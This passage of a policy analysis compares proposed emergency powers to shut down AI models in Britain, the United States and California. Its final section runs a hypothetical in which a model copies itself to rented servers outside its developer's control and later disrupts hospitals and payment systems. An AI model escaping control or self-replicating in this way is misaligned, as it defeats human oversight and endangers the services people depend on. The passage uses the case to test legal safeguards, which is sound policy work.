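Ministers could act earlier than under the last-resort clause because a threat is enough. A direction can require a company to remove, disable or modify equipment and services. Narayan stressed that the list of possible requirements is not exhaustive, so a minister could probably order a data centre to isolate the machines running a dangerous model.

In the Lords, the government proposed extending clause 43 to other companies that provide essential goods or services, meaning those whose loss could disrupt an essential activity. An AI developer might qualify if hospitals or banks depended on its model. Ministers would first have to name the company, or a group that includes it, in regulations. In urgent cases, the regulations could take effect immediately, but they would lapse unless both Houses approved them within 28 days, not counting longer parliamentary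 breaks.

A second government proposal on the UK Parliament's list would let ministers direct a company to stop using another company's products, wherever in the world the supplier is based. The minister would only have to consider that using the products "could" create a national security risk, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. Britain's existing power to remove suppliers such as Huawei covers only public communications networks, but the new one could apply to hospitals, banks and power stations. A minister could therefore remove an American AI model from essential services without ordering its developer to do anything.

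Ministers can give directions in secret. Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman, asked in the Commons committee how Parliament would know that a secret direction existed. According to TheyWorkForYou, Narayan answered that the government would lay directions before Parliament but might not be able to present some information in public. This is a weak safeguard against a government that uses national security to hide a mistake. Clement-Jones has proposed letting companies appeal to a tribunal, both against findings that they broke a direction and against the resulting penalties. The tribunal would decide the case afresh instead of considering only whether the minister had acted reasonably.

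### The government's refusal and its October plans

The government rejected the last-resort clause in September 2026, mainly because it would not stop models abroad. LBC reports that officials were still considering "further targeted interventions" for the most serious risks.

On 12 October, when the bill was still in the Lords, Narayan (2026) announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government was preparing plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. The government was also considering changes to the bill to deal with loss of control, including ways to identify and report near misses. He did not propose a new shutdown power.

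The September refusal is hard to reconcile with the government's own bill. Directions under clause 43 would not stop a model from running abroad either, but ministers consider them worth having. The government may prefer them because it can describe them as cyber security measures, use them selectively and avoid promising that it can turn AI off. But data centres and AI companies cannot easily prepare for a shutdown that the bill never mentions, whereas the last-resort clause would require them to hold emergency exercises.

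### From SB 1047 to California's recommendation

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers, before training a very large model, to have the ability to shut it down completely. The requirement covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It applied only to copies that the developer controlled.

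Under California's SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to ask a court to order a shutdown. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. The same objection would apply to the AI Kill Switch Act, which also uses SB 1047's $100 million figure.

By November 2026, Newsom's administration was recommending that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown. Published accounts differ on what would trigger an order and on whether officials would need "credible" or "compelling" evidence. Credible evidence is what a sensible person could believe, which is close to reasonable grounds. Compelling evidence sounds more like clear and convincing evidence. California's legislature would have to choose one standard and define it.

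California's plan to keep the order in force during a court challenge would be easier to defend if the legislature required compelling evidence or made the order expire quickly.

### The main texts compared

| | AI Kill Switch Act | British last-resort clause, Lords version | British national security direction, clause 43 | California's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident "has occurred" | An AI-related compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | An actual or threatened compromise that risks national security | An emergency, or an imminent catastrophic threat |
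| How sure the official must be | The Secretary "determines" it | "Reasonable grounds to believe" | The minister must judge it | "Credible" or "compelling" evidence, depending on the press account |
| Who receives the order | A large AI company | A data centre or a large-scale AI provider | A regulated company, and other essential suppliers if the government's amendment passes | AI companies |
| Review | Petition to the Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | High Court, expressly only for enforcement action | Ordinary judicial review | A court challenge, with the order still in force |
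| Stage | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Tabled in the Lords by August 2026 | In a bill before the Lords in October 2026 | Recommended in November 2026 |

The British clause requires the most evidence of danger and the American bill the least. The clause 43 direction is the most flexible and the hardest for outsiders to check.

### Objections to a shutdown power

Britain should have the power to order a shutdown even though, as the government objects, an order could not stop copies abroad. It could still stop a copy in a Manchester data centre from attacking hospitals in Leeds. The objection is weaker in the United States, where developers of many leading models hold the originals and can switch off their services worldwide, unless someone has published a model's weights or a copy has escaped.

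A shutdown can also harm people who depend on the model. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure only when making rules about companies' technical controls. A shutdown order must be proportionate to the incident, and the company must tell users how the order might affect them, but the Secretary does not have to consider those effects before issuing it. The Secretary could therefore overlook a hospital that would lose its AI service. Congress could avoid this by requiring the Secretary to check for such users first and, where possible, move them to a backup.

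Some people worry that emergency powers will discourage investment. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the American bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He argues that companies able to control their AI systems will win customers in riskier industries. This is a good argument for making companies install an off switch, but a weaker one for letting the government use it, because customers who trust a supplier's judgement may still worry about how a politician would use the switch.

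The most serious concern is that officials could abuse the power to order a shutdown. The American definition of loss of control is so broad that they could probably find an incident at any large AI company they disliked. The administration's disputes with Anthropic in 2026 show why companies might worry. The sponsors' main answer is a graduated response, in which a minor incident should lead only to a minor measure. That helps if judges enforce it quickly, but the bill does not require them to. A written statement of the evidence and an automatic expiry date would protect companies better without delaying the first order.

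### The replication case under the proposals

In stage one, experts disagree about whether the model copied itself to rented servers. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could subpoena the developer's logs before deciding whether an incident had occurred. If the model copied itself, that would be a loss of control. In the first section's example there is a 60 per cent chance of this, which would be enough if a court read "determines" to mean "finds more likely than not". If a person stole the weights, there might be no covered incident.

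The British last-resort clause would probably not apply yet. If the model rented the servers through a valid account, it may not have compromised any system that the bill covers. The 12 per cent chance of serious harm within a week might also fall short of a "reasonable likelihood". A clause 43 direction is more likely to be available because a threatened compromise is enough. If the suspect servers were in a large British data centre and the minister judged that there was a risk to national security, the minister could order the operator to hand over information and isolate the servers. In California, the disputed logs might count as credible evidence but almost certainly not as compelling evidence.

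In stage two, investigators have confirmed that the copy exists, but it has done no damage. If the model made the copy, that clearly meets the American trigger, and the Secretary could suspend the original. But the Secretary can give orders only to the "covered entity at issue", which here is the developer. An ordinary hosting company does not sell access to the escaped model or earn $500 million from it, so the Secretary could not order the company to disconnect the copy.

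Under clause 43, a British minister could order the shutdown of a copy of an AI system if it was in a regulated data centre. The bill excludes data centres below a certain electrical capacity, so a few machines in a small building might not be covered. Kidron has proposed letting Ofcom regulate a smaller data centre if an incident there would seriously affect the economy or daily life. Under the last-resort clause, the minister would still need reasonable grounds to believe that the copy had compromised a system covered by the bill and posed a catastrophic risk.

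By stage three, the copy is disrupting hospitals and payment systems. The Lords version of the last-resort clause now applies if the copy is running in a data centre, though Sobel's version might not. Under clause 43, the minister could also direct hospitals to cut their connections to the copy. The American Secretary can easily prove an incident but still cannot give orders to an ordinary hosting company. California's government has acknowledged a similar limit on its proposed power. Congress could fix the American bill's main weakness by letting the Secretary give orders to anyone whose computers are running the escaped system.
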